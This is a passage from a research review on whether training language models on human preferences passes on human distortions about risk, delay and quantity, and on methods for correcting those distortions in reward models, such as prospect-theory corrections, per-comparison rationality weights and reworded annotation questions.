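| Nothing (starting model) | 81% | 4% | 15% | $6.98 |
| Harmlessness | 0% | 100% | 0% | $5.00 |
| Helpfulness | 0% | 99% | 1% | $4.98 |
| Honesty | 1% | 66% | 33% | $4.62 |
| All three | 0% | 2% | 98% | $1.82 |

The model tuned on all three sets was also cautious with realistic investments. When the prompt included average returns from past recessions, the model put 4% of its money in shares, compared with 43% for the starting model. It staked the least even when prompted to be risk-loving.

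Cautious annotators are an unlikely cause of this shift, though they could produce one in this direction. The team found that only the harmlessness questions had anything to do with risk, and tuning on those alone made the model risk-neutral, not risk-averse. The fully tuned model also became noncommittal when it forecast companies' investment from their earnings calls. On a scale from −1 to 1, its average forecast was 0.001, compared with 0.124 for the starting model. It seems to have learned to be guarded in general rather than to weigh odds as humans do.

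The coin toss can't measure how strong the aversion is, because its expected profit is zero. A risk-neutral investor has no reason to prefer one stake to another, and under expected utility anyone even slightly averse to risk should stake nothing. The result may also depend on the starting model. Another version of Mistral in the same paper called itself risk-loving in only 16% of its answers.

Later comparisons show smaller changes. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compares pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of two open models on a 13-question investor questionnaire, where a higher score means more appetite for risk. Llama scored 27.8 before tuning and 25.6 after, while Qwen scored 26.9 before and 22.7 after. All four scores are in the range that the questionnaire's designers call average.

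Prompts had a much larger effect. The tuned Llama scored 42.2 when prompted to make aggressive choices and 14.7 when prompted to make cautious ones, a difference of 27.5 points, compared with about 10 points for the pretrained version. Tuning changed how readily the model followed such instructions more than it changed its default attitude.

The same team then had the models choose between gambles and looked for a utility function that predicted their choices. The best function predicted 94% of the tuned Llama's choices but only 70% of the pretrained version's. For Qwen, the figures were 83% and 75%. For a Llama model trained to reason step by step, the best function predicted only 60%.

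The paper calls its third group of models "RLHF-aligned", but this group seems to consist of the reasoning models. Meta had also trained the instruction-tuned Llama on human preferences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback. It also doesn't test for probability weighting, because the paper's general formula multiplies each outcome's value by its stated probability. A model that overweighted rare outcomes would appear hard to predict.

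Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, gave seven models a set of lotteries that economists had used with people, then estimated the parameters of prospect theory, including a probability weighting curve, from the models' choices. The theory described two models' choices too poorly to meet the team's standard, so the table gives results for the other five. It includes the weight of a 10% chance, calculated from each fitted curve.

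| | Weight of a 10% chance | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier study | 17% | 2.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 19% | 0.57 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 14% | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13% | 1.21 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.1% | 4.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.03% | 0.01 |

Three models overweight a 10% chance, as people do, and two give it almost no weight. Loss aversion ranges from far above the human level to a value at which losses hardly count, which the researchers interpret as a sign of irregular choices. If annotators had passed on the usual human overweighting of small probabilities, the models' weightings should be more similar than they are.

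The team then replaced the numbers with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", matching each phrase to the numerical probability that each model treated as equivalent. The models' choices became less consistent and the fitted parameters changed, although a stable attitude to risk should not be affected by this substitution. Some of the change may come from imperfect matching, since the team had to rescale the probabilities for each pair of phrases to add up to 100%. Even so, parameters estimated from numerical gambles may be a poor guide to how a model treats risks described in words.

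A model's risk preferences can also depend on whether it reasons before answering. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several open models, some of them with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B took a gamble almost exactly when its expected value was higher than the sure amount. Its fitted probability weighting curve was nearly straight, and it showed little loss aversion. Without reasoning, models' choices often barely depended on expected value. Qwen3 is the same network in both modes, so a model with a single training history could show either pattern, depending on how it is tested.

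The prompts in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* forbade GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash from calculating expected values, which may be why their choices look so much less rational than Qwen3-4B's. The main risk test in *Sparks of Rationality* may make models look more rational than they are, because it used probabilities between 30% and 70% and so doesn't show how a reasoning model treats a 1% risk.

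The reasoning models still departed from expected value, though not always as people do. When Tak and colleagues had Qwen3-4B price everyday goods, its average buying price was $7.89 and its average selling price for the same goods was $5.17. People usually ask more for something they own than they would pay to buy it. Most of the models also nearly always chose a gamble with known 50-50 odds over one with unknown odds. People have the same preference, but it is much weaker.

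Larger models seem to handle stated probabilities better. *Utility Engineering* inferred the values that models place on outcomes and on gambles over them. In larger models, the value of a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. This trend is hard to explain if feedback from people who distort probabilities is the main influence on these choices.

### Delay

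The most human-like result on delay is that GPT-4o's discounting of money is close to hyperbolic. *Utility Engineering* compared $1,000 now with later sums of $500 to $30,000. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now, which gives the weight of money at that delay. A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's weights closely, and an exponential fitted them poorly. Across other models, larger ones fitted the hyperbola better and the exponential worse.

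The researchers left models with inconsistent answers out of the main analysis, so the finding applies only to models that already have an orderly discount curve. This exclusion can matter a lot. Tak and colleagues offered models a smaller sum sooner or a larger one later, with delays of up to 180 days, and most of the models showed no orderly pattern, including several with reasoning on. Qwen3-4B even accepted longer waits for less extra money. The clearest exception was Qwen3-8B, which required more money for longer waits with reasoning on or off. Most of these models are small, which could explain why the two studies' results differ.

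A model can discount delayed rewards hyperbolically, as people do, and still be more patient than they are. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave models a 27-question test that psychologists use with people. The models' discount rates were below 0.005 per day, while the human rate was about 0.013. At the human rate, money due in a year is worth 17% of the same sum now, whereas the models valued it at 35% or more. Step-by-step reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

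By this measure, the models are three to eight times less impatient than people, which suggests that preference training did not fully copy annotators' discounting. Annotators' choices may still involve discounting, because ordinary comparisons rarely reveal it.

Some models also fail to account for the consequences of a delay. The same team offered Qwen3-4B-Instruct $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and gave it a deadline of between one and five years. Only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model chose the larger payment about half the time, depending largely on the order of the options. Without a deadline, the order made no difference. A model can therefore have what looks like a stable preference about waiting and still ignore what the wait would mean. Among 30 models, only some of the leading commercial ones, such as GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose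 a payment that met the deadline at least 95% of the time.

The prompt can shift time preferences as well as risk preferences. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future.

Researchers can also shift a model's time preferences without changing the prompt. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) compared the internal activity of Qwen3-32B on short-term and long-term answers, then used the difference to push the model towards one or the other. They asked it to advise a user who could take one sum now or a larger one after a delay of between an hour and ten years. Without a push, the model on average recommended waiting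 once the later sum was 2.7 times as large. A strong push towards the long term lowered this to 1.1, and an equal push the other way raised it to 8.3. These pushes were large compared with the model's normal activity, so they show that the preference can change, but not that it varies this much in ordinary use.

### Magnitude and losses

Marks and Vollberg asked nine tuned models to rate, from −50 to +50, how it would feel to win or lose amounts between £0.20 and £12. When each amount appeared in a separate prompt, the ratings grew very slowly with the amount. The power functions describing this growth had exponents between 0.01 and 0.37, compared with 0.88 for people's choices about money. An exponent of 0.88 means that winning £12 is valued 37 times as much as winning £0.20, while the models' exponents imply a ratio between 1.04 and 4.5.

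The 0.88 figure may exaggerate the contrast with people because it comes from choices, whereas the bird survey's exponent of 0.02 comes from people who each saw only one quantity.

Two of the models also rated several amounts in one prompt, and their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98. When they rated one amount at a time but could see their earlier ratings, the exponents were in between, at about 0.34 to 0.56.

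In separate prompts, eight of the nine models rated gains more intensely than equal losses, whereas people doing the same task rate the two about equally. Gemini-3-flash gave large gains the highest possible rating but put large losses only about halfway down the negative side of the scale.

This asymmetry mostly disappeared when the models chose between a sure amount and a 50-50 gamble. Estimates of loss aversion ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, all below the human average of about 1.96. Most models were still mildly cautious, usually taking the sure amount when it equaled the gamble's expected value.

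Models' choices between quantities can still imply that each additional unit adds less value than the one before. *Utility Engineering* had models choose between different amounts of various goods, including human lives, and found that value often grew with the logarithm of the amount. With logarithmic growth, going from 100 lives to 1,000 adds only as much value as going from 10 to 100.

The two results may differ because the researchers measured value differently. Marks and Vollberg asked for a number, whereas *Utility Engineering* inferred value from how consistently a model chose one option over another, much as the Bradley-Terry model does. Reward models are also trained on choices, so the logarithmic curve is probably closer to what they would learn.

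### Feedback or pretraining?

Marks and Vollberg found the same pattern of ratings in Llama-3.1-405B before any instruction tuning or preference training. The model's exponent was about 0.07, and it rated a £5 gain at +41 and a £5 loss at −32. This result, which they treat as preliminary, suggests that a model can acquire strong insensitivity to magnitude from text alone. But none of the nine tuned models was built from this one, so we can't tell from this comparison whether later training strengthens or weakens the pattern.

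In *Instructed to Bias* (2023), Itay Itzhak and colleagues found that three cognitive biases, including the certainty effect, were stronger in instruction-tuned models than in pretrained ones. The certainty effect is people's tendency to give a sure outcome extra weight over a nearly sure one.

That result suggests that tuning causes the biases, but their later experiment points to pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky swapped the instruction data of two pretrained models and tested the resulting models for more than 30 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Both findings can be true if tuning brings out tendencies that models acquire in pretraining. Neither experiment isolates the effect of human comparisons.

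Pretraining affects reward models too, as Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical comparisons and settings, then repeated the earlier test of one-word answers about the greatest thing ever. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already differed in the same way.

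With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. In another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the gap, but reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two. A Llama and a Gemma reward model from another team also still differed after training on more than 630,000 comparisons with a method designed to preserve more of the original model.

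This experiment holds the human data fixed, so the remaining differences can't come from the annotators. It measures values attached to single words, not attitudes to risk, delay or quantity. But pretraining probably has at least as much influence on those attitudes, because ordinary preference data contain few comparisons that would correct them.

To isolate the annotators' influence, an experiment has to keep the starting model fixed and change only the preferences in its training data. Wang, Li and Chen came closest, but used a computer program instead of human annotators. The program chose between pairs of gambles according to a utility function the researchers had picked. They then trained language models on its choices, in one case by direct preference optimisation. Training changed the models' attitudes to risk more reliably than instructions or examples in the prompt did.

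Models can therefore learn an attitude to risk from preference data that consist of explicit choices between gambles. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary annotation has this effect, since most comparisons of chatbot answers don't state any odds. A stronger test would train two copies of one pretrained model on comparisons of the same realistic plans, the first using choices made by real annotators and the second using choices made by a program that weighs the stated probabilities correctly. If only the first copy then overweighted rare harms, the annotators' choices would be the cause.

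## Which corrections have been tried, and how well do they work?

Health economists faced this problem long before anyone trained a reward model. To decide whether a treatment is worth its cost, they need a number for how bad an illness is. One way is to ask people what risks they would take to be cured, but the number will be wrong if people distort those risks.

### Correcting the answers afterwards

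In a standard gamble, a person imagines having an illness for 20 years. A treatment would restore full health with probability p but otherwise kill them at once, and they name the p at which they would find the treatment and life with the illness equally good. Let full health be worth 1, death 0 and life with the illness U. Under expected utility theory, U equals p, so someone who would accept up to a 10% risk of death values life with the illness at 0.90.

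Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, kept expected utility as the rule for making decisions but used prospect theory to interpret people's answers. For the standard gamble, their correction takes life with the illness as the reference point. A cure is then a gain of 1 − U, and death is a loss of U, which loss aversion multiplies by λ. A person who is indifferent has

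w⁺(p) · (1 − U) = λ · w⁻(1 − p) · U

and therefore

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ · w⁻(1 − p))

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting curves for gains and losses. With the 1992 parameters, a 90% chance of a cure has a weight of 0.71 and a 10% chance of death has 0.17, which loss aversion raises to 0.38. The corrected value is 0.71/(0.71 + 0.38) = 0.65. Probability weighting alone would have lowered the answer from 0.90 to 0.81, and loss aversion alone to 0.80.

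| Highest risk of death accepted | U, uncorrected | U, corrected | Death compared with the illness, uncorrected | Death compared with the illness, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 100 times as bad | 11 times |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.65 | 10 times | 2.9 times |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 2 times | 1.4 times |

An uncorrected estimate exaggerates how bad death is relative to the illness, most of all when the risk is small. An outcome-level reward learner similarly exaggerates how bad rare harms are.

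Researchers can't check corrected utilities against the true value of an illness, so they test such corrections by asking in two ways that should give the same answer. In an experiment, Bleichrodt and colleagues found that people's utilities differed depending on whether they named a probability or a sure outcome, and that the correction removed the difference. They recommend using corrected utilities when analysts can't resolve the inconsistencies with the person.

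Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias*, measured each person's curves instead of using average ones. They analysed answers from 97 students in Rotterdam, using an extension of the trade-off method to separate value from probability weighting. The students also valued three health states by both the standard gamble and a time trade-off, which asks how many years of full health are as good as 20 years in that state.

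Before correction, the standard gamble gave values 0.09 to 0.13 higher than the time trade-off. Correcting with the measured curves reduced the gap to between 0.01 and 0.04, which was no longer statistically significant. Correcting with formulas fitted to each student's answers left a significant gap of 0.09 to 0.11. The choice of formula therefore matters even when the data come from the same person.

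Agreement between two methods doesn't prove that either is right. After correction, both put the mildest state at about 0.5, while the official Dutch value, based on a national sample, is 0.876. The correction also depends on people treating the illness as their reference point. Lipman and colleagues acknowledge that some people may use full health instead, in which case the formula doesn't apply.

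Using the 1992 parameters would have overcorrected these students' answers. The students' median weighting parameters were 0.92 for gains and 0.84 for losses, much closer to 1 than the 1992 figures, and their median loss aversion was 2. These values correct a stated 0.90 to 0.77, while the 1992 figures correct it to 0.65. *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off* (Lipman, Attema and Versteegh, 2022) extended the approach to delay by measuring how 150 members of the public discount future years of life.

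A developer with an outcome-level learner could make a similar correction by dividing the learned size of a harm by w(p)/p. The next table shows the result of using the average factor from Imai and colleagues' meta-analysis (4.1 at a probability of 1%) when the annotators differ from that average. The true size of the harm is 100.

| Annotators' sensitivity to probability | Learned size of the harm | After dividing by 4.1 |
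|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 700 | 171 |
| 0.68 (average) | 410 | 100 |
| 0.80 | 240 | 59 |
| 1 (no distortion) | 100 | 24 |

A rough correction is better than none for annotators whose distortion is anywhere near the average. For annotators who don't distort the probability at all, however, the correction makes a fatal accident look a quarter as serious as it is. A developer who fears understating a harm more than overstating it therefore has reason to measure how the annotators distort probability before applying a correction.

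A response-level reward model has no separate value for the harm that the developer could divide, so the developer would have to correct either the comparisons or the score of each answer that states a risk.

### Inferring the bias together with the reward

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that estimates both a person's preferences and their discount rate from the same behaviour. In their main example, someone walking towards a vegetarian café goes into a doughnut shop on the way.

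As an example with invented numbers, suppose the doughnut shop is five steps from the start and the café is eight. The route to the café passes a point one step from the shop and four steps from the café. A doughnut is worth 10, and the person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per step without foreseeing a change of mind. At the start, a doughnut feels worth 10/6, so the person sets off for the café only if it is worth more than 15. Next to the shop, a doughnut feels worth 10/2, so they give in only if the café is worth less than 25. A learner that sees them set off for the café and then give in can therefore infer that the café is worth between 15 and 25.

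With k = 0.2, the same path implies a value between 13 and 15. No value fits the path when k = 0, so a learner that assumes consistent planning has to treat part of the path as a mistake.

The learner assigns probabilities to many combinations of how much the person values each restaurant, which restaurants they believe are open, their discount rate and their level of random error. These combinations include people who don't discount, who discount naively, and who foresee their own temptation. The learner then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of each combination that would make the observed path likely. When the simulated person went to the doughnut shop on two trips and the café on one, the learner assigned a 59% probability that they preferred the café. A learner that didn't model time inconsistency inferred that they preferred doughnuts.

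A probability of 59% supports only a weak conclusion, which is appropriate after three trips. It is higher if the learner's initial assumptions make large random errors unlikely. Other paths have several good explanations. For example, someone who takes a longer route to the café may be avoiding the doughnut shop, or may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

To compare these inferences with human ones, Evans and colleagues showed 120 people a path, along with earlier trips suggesting that the person liked the café, and asked them to rate possible explanations. Participants rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it highest, depending on the path. This is evidence that the learner interprets behaviour much as people do. The study doesn't test whether the learner can recover anyone's real preferences, because the researchers made up the paths.

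The approach requires the designer to know the form of the bias, though not its strength. The same is true of Tung and colleagues' robot learner, which fitted the parameters of prospect theory along with the reward.

Shah and colleagues tried to do without it by having a neural network imitate the person's planning. They simulated 8,000 tasks on small grids, each with seven rewarded or penalised squares. In one version, the network learned from 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. They planned with the inferred rewards and measured what share of the highest possible true reward this earned. The table gives the results for simulated people who also made random errors.

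| Simulated person | Learner assumes perfect planning | Learner assumes only random errors | Learner imitates the person's planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, doesn't foresee temptation | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% |
| Hyperbolic, foresees temptation | 51.5% | 74.5% | 98.8% |
| Overestimates the likeliest result | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% |
| Underestimates the likeliest result | 86.7% | 91.3% | 91.2% |

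Imitation worked very well for hyperbolic discounting. It didn't help with misjudged probabilities, where assuming random errors worked as well or better. The bias in the last row is the closest to overweighting rare outcomes, because a person who underestimates the most likely outcome must overestimate the others.

Requiring known rewards for 7,000 tasks is demanding. The other version instead assumes that people plan reasonably well. Its network first learns to plan perfectly and then adjusts to the person's behaviour. Averaged over all the simulated people, including some who made no random errors, this version earned about 86% of the possible reward, against 90% for the version with known rewards. Without the first step it earned about 3%, so most of its performance depended on the assumption that people plan well.

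For a simulated person without any bias, the networks also did worse than an exact planning algorithm, earning about 87% compared with 98%.

### Trusting some choices less

A simpler approach is to adjust the rationality parameter β without modelling the bias. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, the learner first estimates β from 20 answers about tasks with known rewards, then infers an unknown reward from five more answers.

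In simulations, fitting β gave better results than assuming β = 1 when people discounted too steeply or gave too much weight to the most intense moments of an experience. For people with both biases, fitting β reduced average regret from 0.37 to 0.11, on a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true reward and 1 is no better than acting at random. A learner that knew the exact biases reached 0.05.

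Fitting β on practice tasks didn't help with optimists, who think an outcome more likely the better it is. Their best β varies with the reward, so a value estimated on the practice tasks doesn't suit the real one. With steep discounting, the best β is about the same whatever the person wants, so the practice value still works. But when simulated people discounted so steeply that they ignored nearly all of the future, many different rewards explained their behaviour equally well, and fitting β couldn't identify the right one.

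The paper also includes a study in which seven people gave demonstrations through controls that sometimes slipped, and compared pairs of routes on a coloured grid. Fitting β improved the learner's inferences from demonstrations but made no difference with comparisons, which the participants answered almost perfectly. Reward models for language models learn mainly from comparisons, though these are usually harder than the ones in this study.

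With a single β for all choices, a learner trusts biased and unbiased ones equally. Horter and colleagues instead give each comparison its own β. A language model acting as judge reads the prompt, the two answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the main experiment, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. A choice with D = 0.3 therefore has a β of 0.95, while one with D = 0.5 has a β of 0.05.

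The reward model minimises this loss for each comparison:

loss = −log σ(β · (r_chosen − r_rejected))

Every training step widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, with a force of

β · σ(−β · (r_chosen − r_rejected))

If the two answers start with equal scores, the force is β/2. Suppose three annotators choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer, and the judge assigns D = 0.5 to the biased choices and 0.3 to the correct one. The three biased choices together exert a force of 0.07, and the correct choice exerts 0.48 in the opposite direction, so the correct answer ends up with the higher score.

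If biased choices outnumber correct ones three to one, the correct answer still wins if the correct choices have a β more than three times that of the biased ones. A fixed β can't achieve this because it scales both sides equally.

The team tested the method on CogBias, a dataset of about 29,000 questions covering 29 types of bias. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one. By default, simulated annotators chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, used it to fine-tune the language model Mistral-7B, and measured how often the fine-tuned model answered test questions correctly. Before fine-tuning, Mistral-7B was right 42.4% of the time.

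| Biased choices for each correct one | Accuracy with β = 1 | Accuracy with a β for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When incorrect choices outnumbered correct ones three to one, other fixed values of β did about as badly, and so did random ones. Accuracy fell far below the 25% of choices that were correct, because reinforcement learning trains the model towards whichever answer scores higher, even if the annotators were divided. The per-comparison β more than reversed this loss. It also raised the accuracy of another model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% to 60.0%.

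On a smaller dataset, BRU, accuracy was 49.2% with the new method and 9 to 10% with a fixed β. But the test set had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the untuned model wasn't statistically significant.

The result depends heavily on how well the judge identifies the more biased answer. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β for the 21 types of bias in CogBias where the judge was right over 85% of the time. The gain was at most one point for the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time. Horter and colleagues also added noise to the judge's estimates and found that the weights still did more good than harm when the judge's accuracy fell to 57%, though they calculated this from the weights alone, without training new models.

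For some types of bias, the judge systematically picked the wrong answer, so the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each type to find and reverse such errors. They also used questions with known answers to choose k and θ. Since the judge can often identify the biased answer, a developer might simply use its verdict as the label. The experiment compared the method with fixed and random values of β, so it doesn't show whether the annotators' choices added anything to the judge's verdict.

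Lowering β discards a biased choice without using the information in it. In the earlier example, a plan with a 1% risk should score 2 points above the safe plan, but it seems 2 points worse to annotators who treat 1% as 5%. Of 100 annotators, 88 choose the safe plan and 12 the risky one. If the judge again assigns D = 0.5 to the biased choices and 0.3 to the others, the 12 choices of the risky plan outweigh the 88 of the safe one, and the risky plan ends up about 1.5 points ahead.

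The plans are now in the right order, but the size of the gap between their scores depends on the judge's confidence. If D had been 0.55 for the biased choices, the gap would have been 3.3 points. If all 100 annotators had chosen the safe plan, the risky plan would still have scored lower, because no choices would have favored it.

If the weighting curve is known, a correction can use all 100 choices. The annotators overstate the expected loss by 4 points, so adding 4 to the risky plan's score turns its deficit of 2 into the correct lead of 2. This works even if nearly everyone has the same bias, whereas a method that relies on the unbiased minority would then have little data to learn from.

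The tests also provide little evidence about probability weighting, discounting and scope insensitivity, none of which BRU covers. The closest biases it does cover are the base rate fallacy, the conjunction fallacy and the gambler's fallacy, in which people work out a probability wrongly instead of misweighting one they have been told. Insensitivity to sample size resembles scope insensitivity in that people neglect a number, but that number measures the strength of the evidence rather than the amount of good or harm at stake. The 67.6% for CogBias is an average over 29 types of bias, so it doesn't measure performance on any one distortion.

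To detect an overweighted risk, the judge would have to decide that rejecting a plan with a 1% chance of an accident was a mistake. That depends on how bad the accident would be, which the reward model is supposed to learn from people. The conjunction fallacy is easier to detect because it breaks a rule of logic.

### Changing the question

The methods so far take people's choices as given. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to bring those choices closer to what the learner assumes. They used the delivery-van game and two formulas from Knox's earlier study. One formula predicts choices from the summed reward of each route, and the other from its regret.

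The researchers taught all participants the true rewards before asking for preferences, so they could check how well each formula predicted the choices. They tried three interventions, and repeated the second with a different game:

| Intervention | People in each group | Closer to summed reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the summed reward or regret of each route | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
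| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, then ask about another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reword the question | 9 | Yes | Not significantly |

The first intervention requires the true reward, so developers couldn't use it to learn an unknown one, but it shows how much people's choices can change. Participants who saw the figures followed them more closely than the control group did, although nobody had told them to.

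Teaching had a strong effect within the same game. In a second game, about a spaceship, people trained to calculate regret followed that formula no more closely than untrained people. They also reported more difficulty concentrating than people trained to add up rewards, and the researchers suspect that the calculation wore them out. Untrained people already followed the regret formula fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

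Rewording the question is the intervention that takes the least effort. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The first rewording shifted choices significantly towards summed reward, but the effect was small. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, neither of two rewordings significantly shifted choices towards the formula it was meant to promote, and one of them, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly shifted choices towards the other formula.

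The team then fitted rewards to the choices and checked how well the van drove. Most interventions led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's choices did. The clear exception was teaching people to add up rewards within the same game, which made their choices match the formula better but made the van drive worse. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying the reward under that formula. Training people to follow a formula therefore helps only if a learner can recover the reward under it.

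Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not address risk aversion or other kinds of irrationality, but they suggest that similar interventions might work for those too. The earlier results on sampled outcomes, hindsight feedback and side-by-side comparisons support this suggestion.

Showing annotators a calculation may also be more practical for risky plans than it was in the van game. If a plan has a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people, a developer can print "500 people saved on average" beside it without knowing the value of a life. But annotators who rely on that figure will treat value as proportional to the number of people saved, even if on reflection they wouldn't. The van game's rewards were fixed in dollars, so the researchers could tell that an intervention had changed only how people expressed their preferences, but a developer can't check this for real plans.

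### What each approach needs

| Approach | What the developer must know in advance | Tested on people's choices? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers using prospect theory | The weighting curves, loss aversion and reference point | Yes, mostly on students valuing health |
| Infer the bias with the reward | The form of the bias | No, people only judged explanations |
| Learn how the person plans | Some known rewards, or that the person plans well | No |
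| Fit one β | Some choices with known rewards | Yes, on seven people |
| Set β for each comparison | A judge that can recognise the bias, and some labelled examples | No, the researchers constructed the choices |
| Change the question | Which formula the learner will use | Yes, on groups of 9 to 43 |

None of the studies in the table tested its correction on annotators comparing a language model's answers. The first and last methods in the table have the best evidence from people, and both need information that a developer can get. The developer can measure weighting curves with a few thousand extra comparisons and already chooses the learner's formula.

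A developer could also check these two methods against each other, as was done with the standard gamble and the time trade-off. One group of annotators would compare risky plans in the usual way, and the developer would correct their choices using their measured curves. A second group would compare the same plans with the average outcome printed beside each one. If the rewards learned from the two groups agreed, the developer would have some reason to trust the correction, although both rewards could still be wrong in the same direction.

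## Should a reward model keep these distortions or remove them?

Corrections make sense only if developers should remove the distortions. The intended reward reflects what people would want after full consideration, so a distortion belongs in it if people would still endorse it once they understood its implications.

Some evidence suggests that people wouldn't stand by their choices between gambles. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) cites two studies, by Nielsen and Rehbeck and by Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, in which people preferred the axioms of expected utility (the theory's consistency rules) but broke them when choosing between gambles. Those axioms rule out probability weighting but allow caution that comes from diminishing value.

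Oprea says there is little evidence that showing people a gamble's expected value changes how they value it. They may have good reasons to dislike the risk, or they may still find it hard to work out how much risk they want. So a developer who prints the average outcome beside a risky plan can't assume that any remaining caution is a considered preference.

The main argument for keeping the distortions is that removing them is paternalistic. Someone who gives up a lot to avoid a small chance of disaster may care about security for its own sake, and a developer who "corrects" this choice substitutes the developer's judgment for that person's. The worry is greatest for methods like Horter's, which use a language model to determine which human choices to trust less.

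Lepel and Barakat keep the distortions. They assume a person's value and weighting functions are known, perhaps from a survey, and train an agent to act according to them. One of their applications is choosing a pain treatment for an individual patient, who bears the risk.

Annotators mostly judge plans that affect other people, so correcting their probabilities doesn't override the people who will live with the outcome. Copying their habits can impose an average annotator's fear of losses on a user who doesn't share it. If a user asks for a cautious plan, an assistant can provide one without a reward model that overweights small risks for everyone.

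### Is probability weighting really about risk?

Whether a distortion is a mistake depends partly on what causes it. Oprea asked 184 people recruited online to value sets of 100 boxes, some containing $25 and the rest empty. In the lottery version, participants received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the "mirror" version, they received the average of all 100 boxes. With ten full boxes, the lottery gave a 10% chance of $25, and the mirror paid $2.50 for certain. Valuing that mirror at anything other than $2.50 is a mistake, because there is no risk to like or dislike.

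People made much the same errors in both versions. They overvalued sets with few full boxes and undervalued sets with many, and they did the reverse when the boxes contained losses. This fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in one version tended to show them strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62.

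Oprea concludes that lotteries are hard to value because they are complex, so people use rough shortcuts to avoid the effort. Arithmetic doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. On this view, welfare analysis and policy shouldn't accommodate the resulting patterns, although Oprea doesn't deny that people have real attitudes to risk and loss.

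If this is right, reward models should not copy probability weighting, and the problem extends to plans without risk. An annotator who reads that a programme will certainly help 10 of 100 villages might overvalue it for the same reason people overvalue a 10% chance.

In a Data Colada blog post about his work with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu, Uri Simonsohn argues that the experiment confused people. Three quarters of participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. Among those who made none, the median answers matched expected value for mirrors and prospect theory for lotteries. About 21% of all participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

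Careless answers alone can produce the fourfold pattern. Suppose four people in five value every mirror correctly, and the fifth picks a random number between $0 and $25, averaging $12.50. The average answer is 0.8 × 2.50 + 0.2 × 12.50 = $4.50 for a mirror with ten full boxes and $20.50 for one with 90. The group appears to treat 10% as 18% and 90% as 82%, even though no one in it distorts probabilities.

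Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that the questions were meant to teach participants, whose error rate fell as they went along. Even among participants who made no mistakes on them, mean valuations of mirrors differed from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts. About 75% of individual deviations went in that direction, and valuations of mirrors and lotteries were still correlated.

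The reply shows that errors persist among the best-informed participants, but not what causes them. Random answers spread evenly over the scale would also go in the predicted direction 75 to 90% of the time on the fourfold tasks, because the correct values lie near the ends of the scale. A correlation between the two versions could arise because the same people are careless in both.

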